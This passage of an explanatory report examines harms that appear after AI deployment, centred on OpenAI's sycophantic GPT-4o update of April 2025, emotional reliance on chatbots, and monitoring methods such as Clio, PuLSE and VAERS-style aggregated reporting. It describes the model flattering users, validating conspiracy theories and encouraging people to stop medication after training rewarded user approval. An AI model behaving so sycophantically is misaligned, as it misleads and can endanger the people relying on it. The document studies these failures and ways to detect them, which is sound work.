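Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that a developer who can't predict anything can't judge how much to spend on it. Someone in 1908 who had not thought of air pollution could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy argues that most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908.

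This objection is persuasive for chatbots. By 2025 developers had years of experience with earlier chatbots, so they could predict some harms well enough to decide what to monitor.

### How harms emerge in use

A system that passed its tests can still cause harm after release. This can happen in at least six ways:

- People find new uses. OpenAI says that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.
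- A measured target is a poor substitute for the real one. One US health algorithm used the cost of patients' care to stand for how ill they were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less money was spent.
- The inputs change. Developers may test a chatbot on short exchanges, while some users talk to it for hours. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could degrade in long conversations.
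- The system's effects feed back into its data. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded slightly more in one of them. Software that sends patrols to wherever records are highest will send them there. The officers will record more crimes, which gives the software a stronger reason to send them back.
- Small effects accumulate across users. One person who consults a chatbot instead of a friend changes little. If millions do, even people who never use chatbots may have less contact with other humans and less influence on them. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest such a loss of human influence as a hypothesis for researchers to test.
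- The developer updates a live system. In June 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to a model called o4-mini because automated checks were flagging more of its content.

Testers have a reasonable chance of finding a poor target or a faulty update before release, because the problem is already in the system. New uses, feedback and accumulation depend on what people do with the system after release. Several of these mechanisms can also combine, as they did in ChatGPT in 2025.

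### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Each involved reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

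An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total score, the frank answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.45. If it makes up 50%, the frank answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.65, so training now rewards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

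OpenAI believes something similar happened with an update to GPT‑4o. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a longer and more cautious account. The update had also changed ChatGPT's memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If that is correct, testing each change separately could not have revealed the whole problem.

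The combined model also did well in tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions, chose the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tried them on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

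Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought something was off. One member told the reporters that HH was too eager to continue conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees said Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

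The two accounts differ mainly in how specific the warning was. In both, testers had doubts and the company gave more weight to the favourable results from users. Those results were a poor check on the thumbs-up signal because both partly measured whether people liked the responses. If users enjoy flattery, a model that flatters them will score well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising them for nothing. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe complaints about dangerous responses that encouraged people to stop taking their medication or validated conspiracy theories. They think users exposed the problem quickly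 because it affected so many people and the responses were often funny or shocking enough to share.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By Collingridge's standard this mistake was highly correctable, since the company noticed it within days and could undo it within another two days.

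The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but the version OpenAI restored, a March update known as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Returning to a still earlier model would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

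Sycophancy was foreseeable. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged it, so OpenAI had listed the harm before HH but had not tested for it. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI also overrode Model Behavior's objection to HH. If the testers complained only about tone, as OpenAI's account suggests, the warning was weaker and the missing test was the larger failure.

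In OpenAI's defence, a vague objection is limited evidence. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and that testers object to 80% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. An objection then raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 17%, so cancelling every update that testers disliked would mostly stop sound ones. But delaying HH to find out what was bothering the testers would have been reasonable, particularly as OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to reassure it.

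### Earlier warnings about emotional reliance

People had worried about emotional reliance for longer. Laura Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, like the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, covered it only in general terms, in this case as the risk that people may rely too much on systems that seem human. OpenAI's staff had more specific evidence.

In 2020 OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed the chatbots to cope with depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

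Some staff thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The concern returned with GPT-4o. External testers who tried its voice mode in 2024 told it "I'll miss you" when the tests ended. That August, OpenAI published the model's safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), with a section of about 300 words on emotional reliance. The section mentioned that some early users had spoken as if they were forming connections with the model. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compiled a timeline of such public statements and also found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship had begun to rise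 in May 2024.

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) investigated the problem by surveying more than 4,000 users and asking 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. They were surprised that voice mode made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm. But the study shows that people can foresee a harm and still be wrong about how it arises. A developer who had tested only the human-sounding voice, because it seemed the most likely cause of attachment, could have missed reliance among people who typed.

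OpenAI published the study's results in March 2025, a month before it released HH. The study had not led to a test that could stop a launch. The company's investigators searched real conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. The people approving releases therefore had emotional reliance on their list of harms but no test for it. Model Behavior's complaint that HH was too eager to keep people talking came close to a specific warning, but it was about how the model behaved rather than how it would affect users.

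OpenAI did not know how many people the problem affected. Its later estimate of 0.15% of weekly users amounts to about 1.2 million people out of 800 million, although it doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot had harmed. A trial with 1,000 users would be expected to include one or two such users. Someone could have listed the harm correctly years earlier and still thought it too rare to matter.

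Users who grieved for GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 suffered a related harm. Dai, Garcia and colleagues infer from the strength of the reaction that OpenAI had misjudged how users would respond. Precedents included the distress of Replika users and, as Knox and colleagues mention, the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s whose death upset many children. Knox and colleagues also draw on science fiction because its writers sometimes identify a risk long before researchers do. Their list of harmful traits includes the possibility that a companion will be discontinued, but they published the list after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o.

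The backlash also shows how Collingridge's dilemma can apply to software. In April, OpenAI was able to replace a model within a day, to most users' relief. Replacing one was still technically easy in August, but enough people had grown attached to GPT-4o that the company brought it back.

### When to lengthen the list and when to act on it

A longer list would help most with harms that were overlooked or foreseen elsewhere. For example, if Starbucks managers had asked their staff, they could have added unpredictable shifts to whatever they were checking.

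OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in writing in April 2025, so adding it to another list would have achieved little. The company needed a test for it and a rule for what to do if a model failed. The rule mattered because OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception but used them more to track progress than to block launches. After the rollback, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good.

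Building a test can lead to rapid improvement. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI created a test of how the model responds to people with mental health problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports scores of 0.273 for the August version and 0.926 for the October version, where 1 would mean that no response broke the company's rules. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent average use, but a gain that large within two months suggests that the obstacle to improvement had not been mainly technical.

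It is harder to prevent companies from overriding warnings, because their reasons for doing so remain. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal without making its chatbot more sycophantic, but HH had also brought people back more often. If managers want testers' objections to count in such a case, they need to decide what would stop the launch before the trial shows how popular the new version is.

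A longer list, or better use of an existing one, would not catch an unforeseeable harm. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't predict every problem and that it learns about some only from real use. The best a developer can do about such harms is to notice them early and keep the system easy to change.

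## Monitoring systems in use for harms nobody specified

To notice a harm early, somebody has to watch the system while people use it. Most monitoring is specified, meaning engineers decide in advance what counts as a failure and set up an alert for it. Open-ended monitoring involves searching records of use, such as conversations or complaints, for patterns that nobody has described yet.

### Alerts for specified failures

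The simplest specified monitor is a threshold. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, describe one at Microsoft that raises an alert if more than 4% of a service's calls to other software fail within an hour. Other common kinds are:

- Classifiers, which check messages for listed types of content. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies use fast filters on live messages, slower models to re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs.
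- Tests for changed inputs, which compare recent data with the data the developers used. A lender might get an alert if applicants were suddenly much younger than before.
- Tests for falling accuracy, which compare predictions with what happened later, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans.

None of these systems can flag an unlisted harm unless it changes something they already measure. In Chicago, a monitor of how well the microphones recognised gunshots would have missed the delays to emergency calls. A monitor of police response times could have caught the delays, but it would not have identified the microphones as the cause. A harm can also improve the measured value. Many users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so an alert for falling user satisfaction would probably not have gone off.

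Chen and colleagues studied Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. They point out that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors can miss a typical generative AI failure, in which the service returns a gibberish or inappropriate answer without any error. A monitor that counts failed calls would record that as a success. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely.

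The 38.3% is not an estimate of the share of harms that monitors miss. Most of the serious incidents were slow services or failed deployments, which customers notice quickly, whereas someone becoming dependent on a chatbot may not notice. The records also leave out any incident that neither people nor monitors detected.

Specified monitoring works well for familiar failures. Microsoft's engineers fixed incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because the alert often linked to a troubleshooting guide. But 11.0% of the monitors' alerts for AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. Lowering a threshold catches smaller failures but produces more false alarms, a problem that is especially severe for rare harms. Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a classifier catches 90% of these conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the others.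 In a million conversations, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would read more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

### How Clio looks for patterns

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, without staff having to read them all. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

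1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
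4. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, because a small group might identify someone.
5. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.
7. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to particular kinds of writing.

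By Tamkin and colleagues' estimate, processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts were used to ask for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged them one at a time was unlikely to flag them. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them.

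Clio also exposed gaps in Anthropic's monitoring for specified harms. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and looked for groups where the scores didn't match the results of the company's classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and job applications, perhaps because applications contain so much personal information.

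Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises, such as after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited. The other cases of abuse that Tamkin and colleagues describe also broke existing rules. Clio can therefore find unexpected ways of causing a listed harm, but none of the published examples is a new kind of harm.

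### What the accuracy figures measure

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on 20 broad topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a similar test with 18 worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs, it matched 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

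In both tests, Clio received the list of broad topics and had to match its groups to them. The 94% figure therefore measures how well it sorts conversations into known topics, not how likely it is to find a harm nobody has thought of.

The question in the first step also limits what Clio can find. Suppose a user asks for help with a work email and mentions that she no longer talks to anyone except Claude. If the question is what she asked for, the summary will probably be "help with a work email", and her isolation will not appear in the later steps. Clio also summarises each conversation separately, so it would not show that she was talking to Claude more every month. Analysts could ask about signs of isolation instead, but only if they had already thought of that harm.

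Discarding small groups protects privacy but hides rare problems, so for safety investigations Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Privacy is not guaranteed even with all the protections in place. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions from 5,000 conversations, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that systems with layered protections of this type can leak private details.

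### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company ran a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

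The teams saw only the groups and their sizes, not the conversations, which Anthropic acknowledges makes errors hard to catch. The teams first tried their questions on a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers. But people use chatbots more casually in that collection, and some questions that worked there produced misleading groups when the teams applied them to conversations with Claude.

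Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that badly designed questions can cause false alarms. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even if there was none. Harm will then look more common than it is, unless the researcher allows an answer such as "nothing notable". The labelling instructions also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour plainly, and its descriptions are sometimes uncharitable. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that a misphrased question had made them misleading.

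For the same pilot, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues object that the exercise did not adequately cover attackers who plant their own conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Outsiders need a company's help to study its private records, but they can read what its users publish. Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the chatbot, from December 2022 to November 2025.

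Dai and colleagues drew their topics from the posts themselves instead of choosing them beforehand. They converted each post into an embedding and trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few features. They allowed 128 features but only four per post, which pushed the network towards features that many posts shared. A language model then read examples and gave each feature a name, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy". Dai and colleagues set aside 42 features that were too general, too rare or about subjects such as image generation, and had a language model label which of the other 86 applied to each post.

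To look for trends, they calculated the daily share of posts with each feature and averaged it over 30 days. They then fitted a line that could bend only at the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. To check that a bend did not depend on a few unusual posts, they repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples and kept only bends that appeared in at least half of them. They also tested separately for a change of at least 10% over the whole period.

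Many of the changes suggest that ChatGPT was becoming an ordinary tool. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% of the total in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, and posts about education fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. Meanwhile, posts about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%, and posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

The lines for therapy and attachment both bent upwards when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model may not have caused the rise, because OpenAI had also added a memory feature to ChatGPT the month before.

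Therapy and companionship were fairly separate topics. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both. Among the rest, 20% of therapy posts described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 4.9% of companionship posts. Complaints that the model had recently got worse appeared in 6.6% of companionship posts and 1.0% of therapy posts. A company that tracked only "emotional reliance" could therefore miss an update that upset one group and hardly affected the other.

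### Could anyone have noticed at the time?

Dai and colleagues also designed PuLSE, a method that analyses posts as they arrive, and tried it on the same data. It checks whether its current features still describe new posts well by measuring the error in rebuilding the posts from those features. If the error is significantly more than 5% above its original level, PuLSE learns a new set of features. This happened only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

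PuLSE also tests whether the features that an analyst has chosen to track are becoming more common. Testing every day makes false alarms likely: a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated independently on 100 days, has a 99% chance of producing at least one. PuLSE avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets each day that the feature is above its old level:

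new total = old total × (1 + *λ*(*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* is the feature's level that day, *μ* is its old average plus 5%, and *λ* is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the feature's expected level has not risen above *μ*, the total is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 and triggers the alert is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. The chance that a given alert is false is a different figure, because it also depends on how often features really rise. If an analyst tracks several features, each needs a higher alert threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 10%. With 64 features, the threshold for each is 640.

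The date of the alert depends on which feature the analyst tracks and how many others she tracks with it:

| Feature | Alone | One of 3 | One of 10 | One of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 20 Oct 2024 | 29 Oct 2024 | 13 Nov 2024 | 16 Dec 2024 |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | 26 Oct 2024 | 13 Nov 2024 | 30 Nov 2024 | 7 Jan 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | 29 Nov 2024 | 10 Jan 2025 | 23 Mar 2025 | 17 May 2025 |

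The test for emotional reliance starts on the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the others start that March.

PuLSE could thus have flagged the rise in October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update, but only if someone had already picked emotional reliance as one of a few features to watch. That choice is much easier with hindsight. Gratitude rose almost as early, but Dai and colleagues doubt that anyone would have considered it a social concern at the time. Detection also depended on the quality of the features. The therapy feature never triggered an alert when the network had learned its features from the first 16 weeks of posts.

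An analyst could have tracked all 64 features instead of choosing among them, and would still have received an alert in December. But she would probably have received many others too, since posts about hallucinations and lost conversations also became more common over the three years. The 10% limit applies to alerts about features that have not really risen, so it doesn't help an analyst decide which real rises matter.

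OpenAI had already described emotional reliance as a risk in August 2024. An October alert would have added evidence that the problem was growing and a reason to build a test for it before the next update.

### Why 1.9% of messages can matter

Dai and colleagues found 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT from the week after OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o that complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of these posts (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. They contrast their findings with a September 2025 paper by OpenAI's economics team, which reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues.

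The share of messages that are emotional is a poor guide to the effect on people because it does not show how those messages are spread among users. Imagine 100 users who each send 100 messages. If two of them send 95 emotional messages each and the others send none, 1.9% of all messages are emotional, and two people may be in trouble. If 95 users send two emotional messages each, the share is still 1.9%, but perhaps nobody depends on the chatbot. Counting heavy users would not be enough either, because some may benefit while others stop seeing their friends. To estimate the size of the harm, researchers would need to know how many people are worse off and by how much.

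The 30.5% is a share of complaints about one event, so it doesn't measure this either. People who have lost a companion are also probably more likely to post than people who have lost a tool for writing emails. Dai and colleagues treat the contrast only as some evidence of how large the effect was, or how large users felt it to be.

### Who goes unheard

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so their posts can't show how common a problem is among all ChatGPT users. The trends don't seem to come from a few enthusiasts, because most people in the data posted only once. But people tend to post about what strikes them as new or upsetting. Posts about programming became rarer even though people had not stopped using ChatGPT to program. Posts about a harm could likewise become rarer because people have got used to it.

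Some harms never attract much attention. Dai and colleagues point out in their paper on individual reporting that social media mainly exposes problems that spread easily, as sycophancy did. A fault that makes advice slightly worse for people with one uncommon illness might never spread.

Clio and PuLSE also rely on what users write, so they are likely to miss harm to anyone else. If a doctor pastes a patient's records into a chatbot without consent, Clio might group the conversation with other requests to summarise medical notes, and the doctor is unlikely to complain on Reddit. Evidence may also be split among the company that trained the model, the firm that built it into a product and the hospital that bought the product. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that some incidents can be detected only through reports from the people affected.

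## Finding patterns in reports from affected people

Someone whose loan application a bank rejects knows that she was rejected, but she can't tell whether the bank lends to other people with similar finances. If hundreds of applicants report their rejections to the same place, an analyst can look for a pattern that none of them could see alone. In their paper on individual reporting, Dai and colleagues call this aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

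- People affected by a particular system report experiences that they think may have been harmful.
- Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports as they arrive, to learn how the system behaves.
- Some patterns lead to action, such as withdrawing an update or starting an investigation.

The definition requires all the reports to concern one system, which excludes databases of news-reported incidents. It also excludes complaints desks that only settle individual cases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes complaints to the financial company concerned, which must respond. Academics found worrying trends when they analysed the complaints together, but the process concentrates on answering each one.

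The developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body can collect the reports. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty ChatGPT update as soon as reports revealed a problem, but it could also keep the findings to itself. A hospital can warn its doctors about a product it has bought. An outside body such as a charity or regulator can put pressure on the developer, but may know little about the system beyond what the reports contain. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI that meets their definition and is in mainstream use, so the best examples to follow come from other fields.

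### Vaccines and aviation

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS. Shimabukuro, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) explain how it works in *Safety monitoring in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. Anyone can report a health problem that follows a vaccination, even if they are unsure whether the vaccine caused it. Staff translate each report into terms from a standard medical dictionary and request medical records for serious cases. From 2011 to 2014, the system received about 30,000 US reports a year, of which 7% were serious.

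Analysts then look for problems that are unusually common in reports about one vaccine. Suppose 6% of reports about a new vaccine mention seizures, compared with 2% of reports about other vaccines. Dividing 6 by 2 gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. A ratio of at least 2 counts as a statistical signal if at least three reports about the vaccine mention the problem and a statistical test indicates that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

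A signal is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm, because some people fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence. In 2015 an online article used VAERS reports to claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had killed more than 100 Americans in a decade. Many of the reports involved children who already had serious illnesses, or deaths from unrelated causes such as accidents. CDC and FDA doctors reviewed the records and found no pattern suggesting that the vaccine was responsible.

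Reports can also make a real problem look smaller than it is. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, went on sale in the US in 1998. Within nine months, reports had raised suspicion that it caused intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants. The number of reported cases was only approaching the number expected by chance, but officials knew that many cases go unreported. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) cites an estimate that VAERS received reports of 47% of intussusception cases after rotavirus vaccination. At that rate, the true number would be about twice the reported one. CDC suspended its recommendation of RotaShield, and the manufacturer soon withdrew the vaccine.

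In aviation, the people who know most about a mistake may be afraid to report it. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system with the US aviation regulator that protects them. According to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), people who report get immunity from the regulator's enforcement actions, such as the suspension of a pilot's certificate, and the public sees only anonymised reports. A scheme for AI might need similar protections. Without them, a doctor who signed an inaccurate note written by software might prefer to correct it quietly.

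Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems. They recommend that an AI reporting scheme at first require reports of only a few clearly defined, severe events, and accept voluntary reports of milder harms. This would keep regulators from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. The voluntary reports are probably more useful for finding unanticipated harms, since a narrow list of events can include only what its writers have thought of.

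### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of the population

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a method for finding groups that a system harms disproportionately. The analyst needs to know each group's share of the people exposed to the system, *μ*₀. She compares it with the group's share of the reports, *μ*, using a factor *β* that she chooses. For each group, she tests two hypotheses:

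- Null hypothesis: *μ* < *βμ*₀
- Alternative hypothesis: *μ* > *βμ*₀

If a group makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants and *β* is 1.75, the alternative hypothesis is that the group accounts for more than 35% of reports.

A group may be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because its members are more willing to report. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. A group's over-representation depends on both factors:

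*μ*/*μ*₀ = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / population's ratio)

Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the population's average rate. Suppose the group makes at most *b* times as many reports per incident of harm as the population does, and its share of reports is at least *β* times its share of the population. Then its relative risk is at least *β*/*b*.

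If the group over-reports by at most 25%, then *b* is 1.25 and the group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. Its members then suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average.

For example, suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of them in the group. It wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants and receives 100 reports, or one for every ten people harmed. The group sends 35 of these reports. If harmed members of the group are 25% more likely than average to report, each report represents eight people harmed, so 280 members, or 14% of the group, were harmed. The rate for all applicants is 10%, so the group's relative risk is 1.4. If the group reported at the average rate instead, 350 of its members would have been harmed, and its relative risk would be 1.75.

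The analyst can't determine *b* from the reports alone, so she has to assume a value or investigate how people decide to report. She also needs the population shares, which may be hard to get. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* states that the number of people who receive a vaccine is usually unavailable, although COVID-19 was an exception. A charity collecting reports about a chatbot would have a similar problem if the company did not publish who its users were.

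### Testing after every report

To notice a harm early, an analyst has to check for it after every report. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues use limits false alarms with imaginary bets, as PuLSE does for Reddit posts. Each group has its own running total, which starts at 1:

new total = old total × (1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*₀))

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, *λ*, depends on earlier reports.

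If a group makes up 10% of the population, *β* is 2 and *λ* is 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the total by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If 20% of reports come from the group, the expected total stays the same, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If 40% come from the group, the expected total grows by 10% with every report.

As with PuLSE, monitoring more groups requires a higher threshold. Dai and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm equally among the groups. For an overall chance of 10%, the threshold rises from 10 with one group to 290 with 29. Because the money grows by multiplication, reaching 290 at a steady rate of growth takes only about two and a half times as many reports as reaching 10.

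Dai and colleagues also tried two tests that compare the number of reports from a group with the expected number plus a safety margin. The strict test has a margin wide enough to guarantee the 10% limit. The approximate test has a narrower margin, so it needs fewer reports but offers a weaker guarantee.

The 10% limit does not cover the possibility that the reports themselves are wrong.

### The vaccine test

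To try the method on real reports, Dai and colleagues used VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and processed the reports in the order in which they had arrived. With *β* set to 2, all three tests identified men aged 18 to 29 first:

| Test | Reports before alarm for men aged 18–29 | Reports before alarm for boys aged 12–17 |
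|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 (22 February 2021) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Strict count | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |

These figures include myocarditis reports from every group, so the number from young men was lower. The alarms for boys came later partly because US regulators did not authorise the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May.

Later studies confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk. The tests had therefore reached the right result from a small number of reports, and Dai and colleagues think they might have reached it sooner than the original research did. However, the order of the reports affected how quickly the tests raised an alarm. When Dai and colleagues shuffled all the reports 100 times, the betting test had raised an alarm by the hundredth report in about 80 of the runs, and the strict count had done so in about 20.

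### The mortgage test

The second example was harder. Journalists had found, using US mortgage data from 2019, that lenders rejected applicants from some racial groups more often, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 rejected applications at three large lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined the harm as a rejection despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

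None of these applicants had sent a report, so Dai and colleagues simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report, with probabilities from 90% for the healthiest to 10% for those struggling most. In the second, everyone reported. In the third, applicants with worse finances were more likely to report, so many reports did not describe the harm in question. These are the average results of the betting test over 100 random orderings:

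| Who reports most | Reports before first alarm, *β* = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, *β* = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthier finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with worse finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups with a high rate of harm under all three patterns. With less reliable reports, the test tended to raise faster alarms about less severely harmed groups. Raising *β* from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test at least ten times slower. With the first pattern, the strict count never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low *β* and raising it later, which doesn't invalidate the test.

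The results were better than the method could guarantee. In the third pattern, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. An analyst who knew this could have concluded from an alarm at *β* = 1.8 only that the group's relative risk was at least 1.8/2.7, or 0.67, so its harm could have been below average. Dai and colleagues needed the lenders' data to confirm that the flagged groups were worse off, so a charity with only the reports could not have confirmed it.

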